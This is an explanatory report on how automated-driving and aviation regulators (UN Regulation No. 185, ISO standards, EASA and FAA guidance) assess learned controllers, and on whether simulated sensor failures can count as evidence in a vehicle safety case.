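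In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. They require manufacturers to show that their vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties, and UN Regulation No. 185 is the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries from 30 July until the end of January 2027 to object to Regulation No. 185, so it is not yet in force in early December.

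The other version is a global technical regulation, which covers countries such as the United States. Each country that has signed the treaty is expected to begin adopting all or part of the regulation, or explain why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency is updating it and plans to take comments until July 2027, according to a summary on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

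The UN is still developing its rules for learned controllers. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace after an accident. The UK also listed open questions about what should happen after a vehicle makes a safe stop.

Carmakers also follow two voluntary standards that divide the problem by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. Hiding a camera's readings in training imitates the first kind of problem much better than the second. Neither standard sets out a full method for showing that a neural network is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles.

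Aviation rules are stricter. In Europe and the United States, no single failure in an airliner's systems may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could do so must be "extremely improbable". Engineers usually interpret that phrase as less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers therefore rely on analysing the design, which is difficult when a controller's behaviour comes from thousands of learned weights.

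The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers networks trained on fixed datasets and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap gives principles for assuring AI, such as starting with low-risk uses, but no detailed criteria for approving a learned flight controller.

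### Simulated failures as evidence

The EU regulation lets manufacturers use simulation to support their case, especially for situations that are hard to create on a test track. They must show that the simulator's results match physical tests for the situation concerned, and simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation specifies. A proposed amendment to the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits.

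Tests with simulated sensor loss could therefore count as supporting evidence. A manufacturer might simulate thousands of camera failures on bends and then repeat a few dozen on a track. If the simulated car stays within 40 centimetres of the lane centre but the real one drifts by 90, the simulator is not valid for that failure. The results would go into the "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

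The racing-game experiments would barely support such an argument, because nobody has checked their results against a real car. Stating that a policy was trained with sensor dropout would not be enough either, because an authority needs to know how the finished vehicle behaves when a sensor fails. Retraining the policy changes its weights, so the manufacturer would have to check that the earlier results still hold.

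Under the EU regulation, the authority also directly tests how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in false signals that imitate the failure. This is a demanding test of a policy's dependence on one sensor, but the manufacturer's own analysis has to cover faults that disable several units at once.
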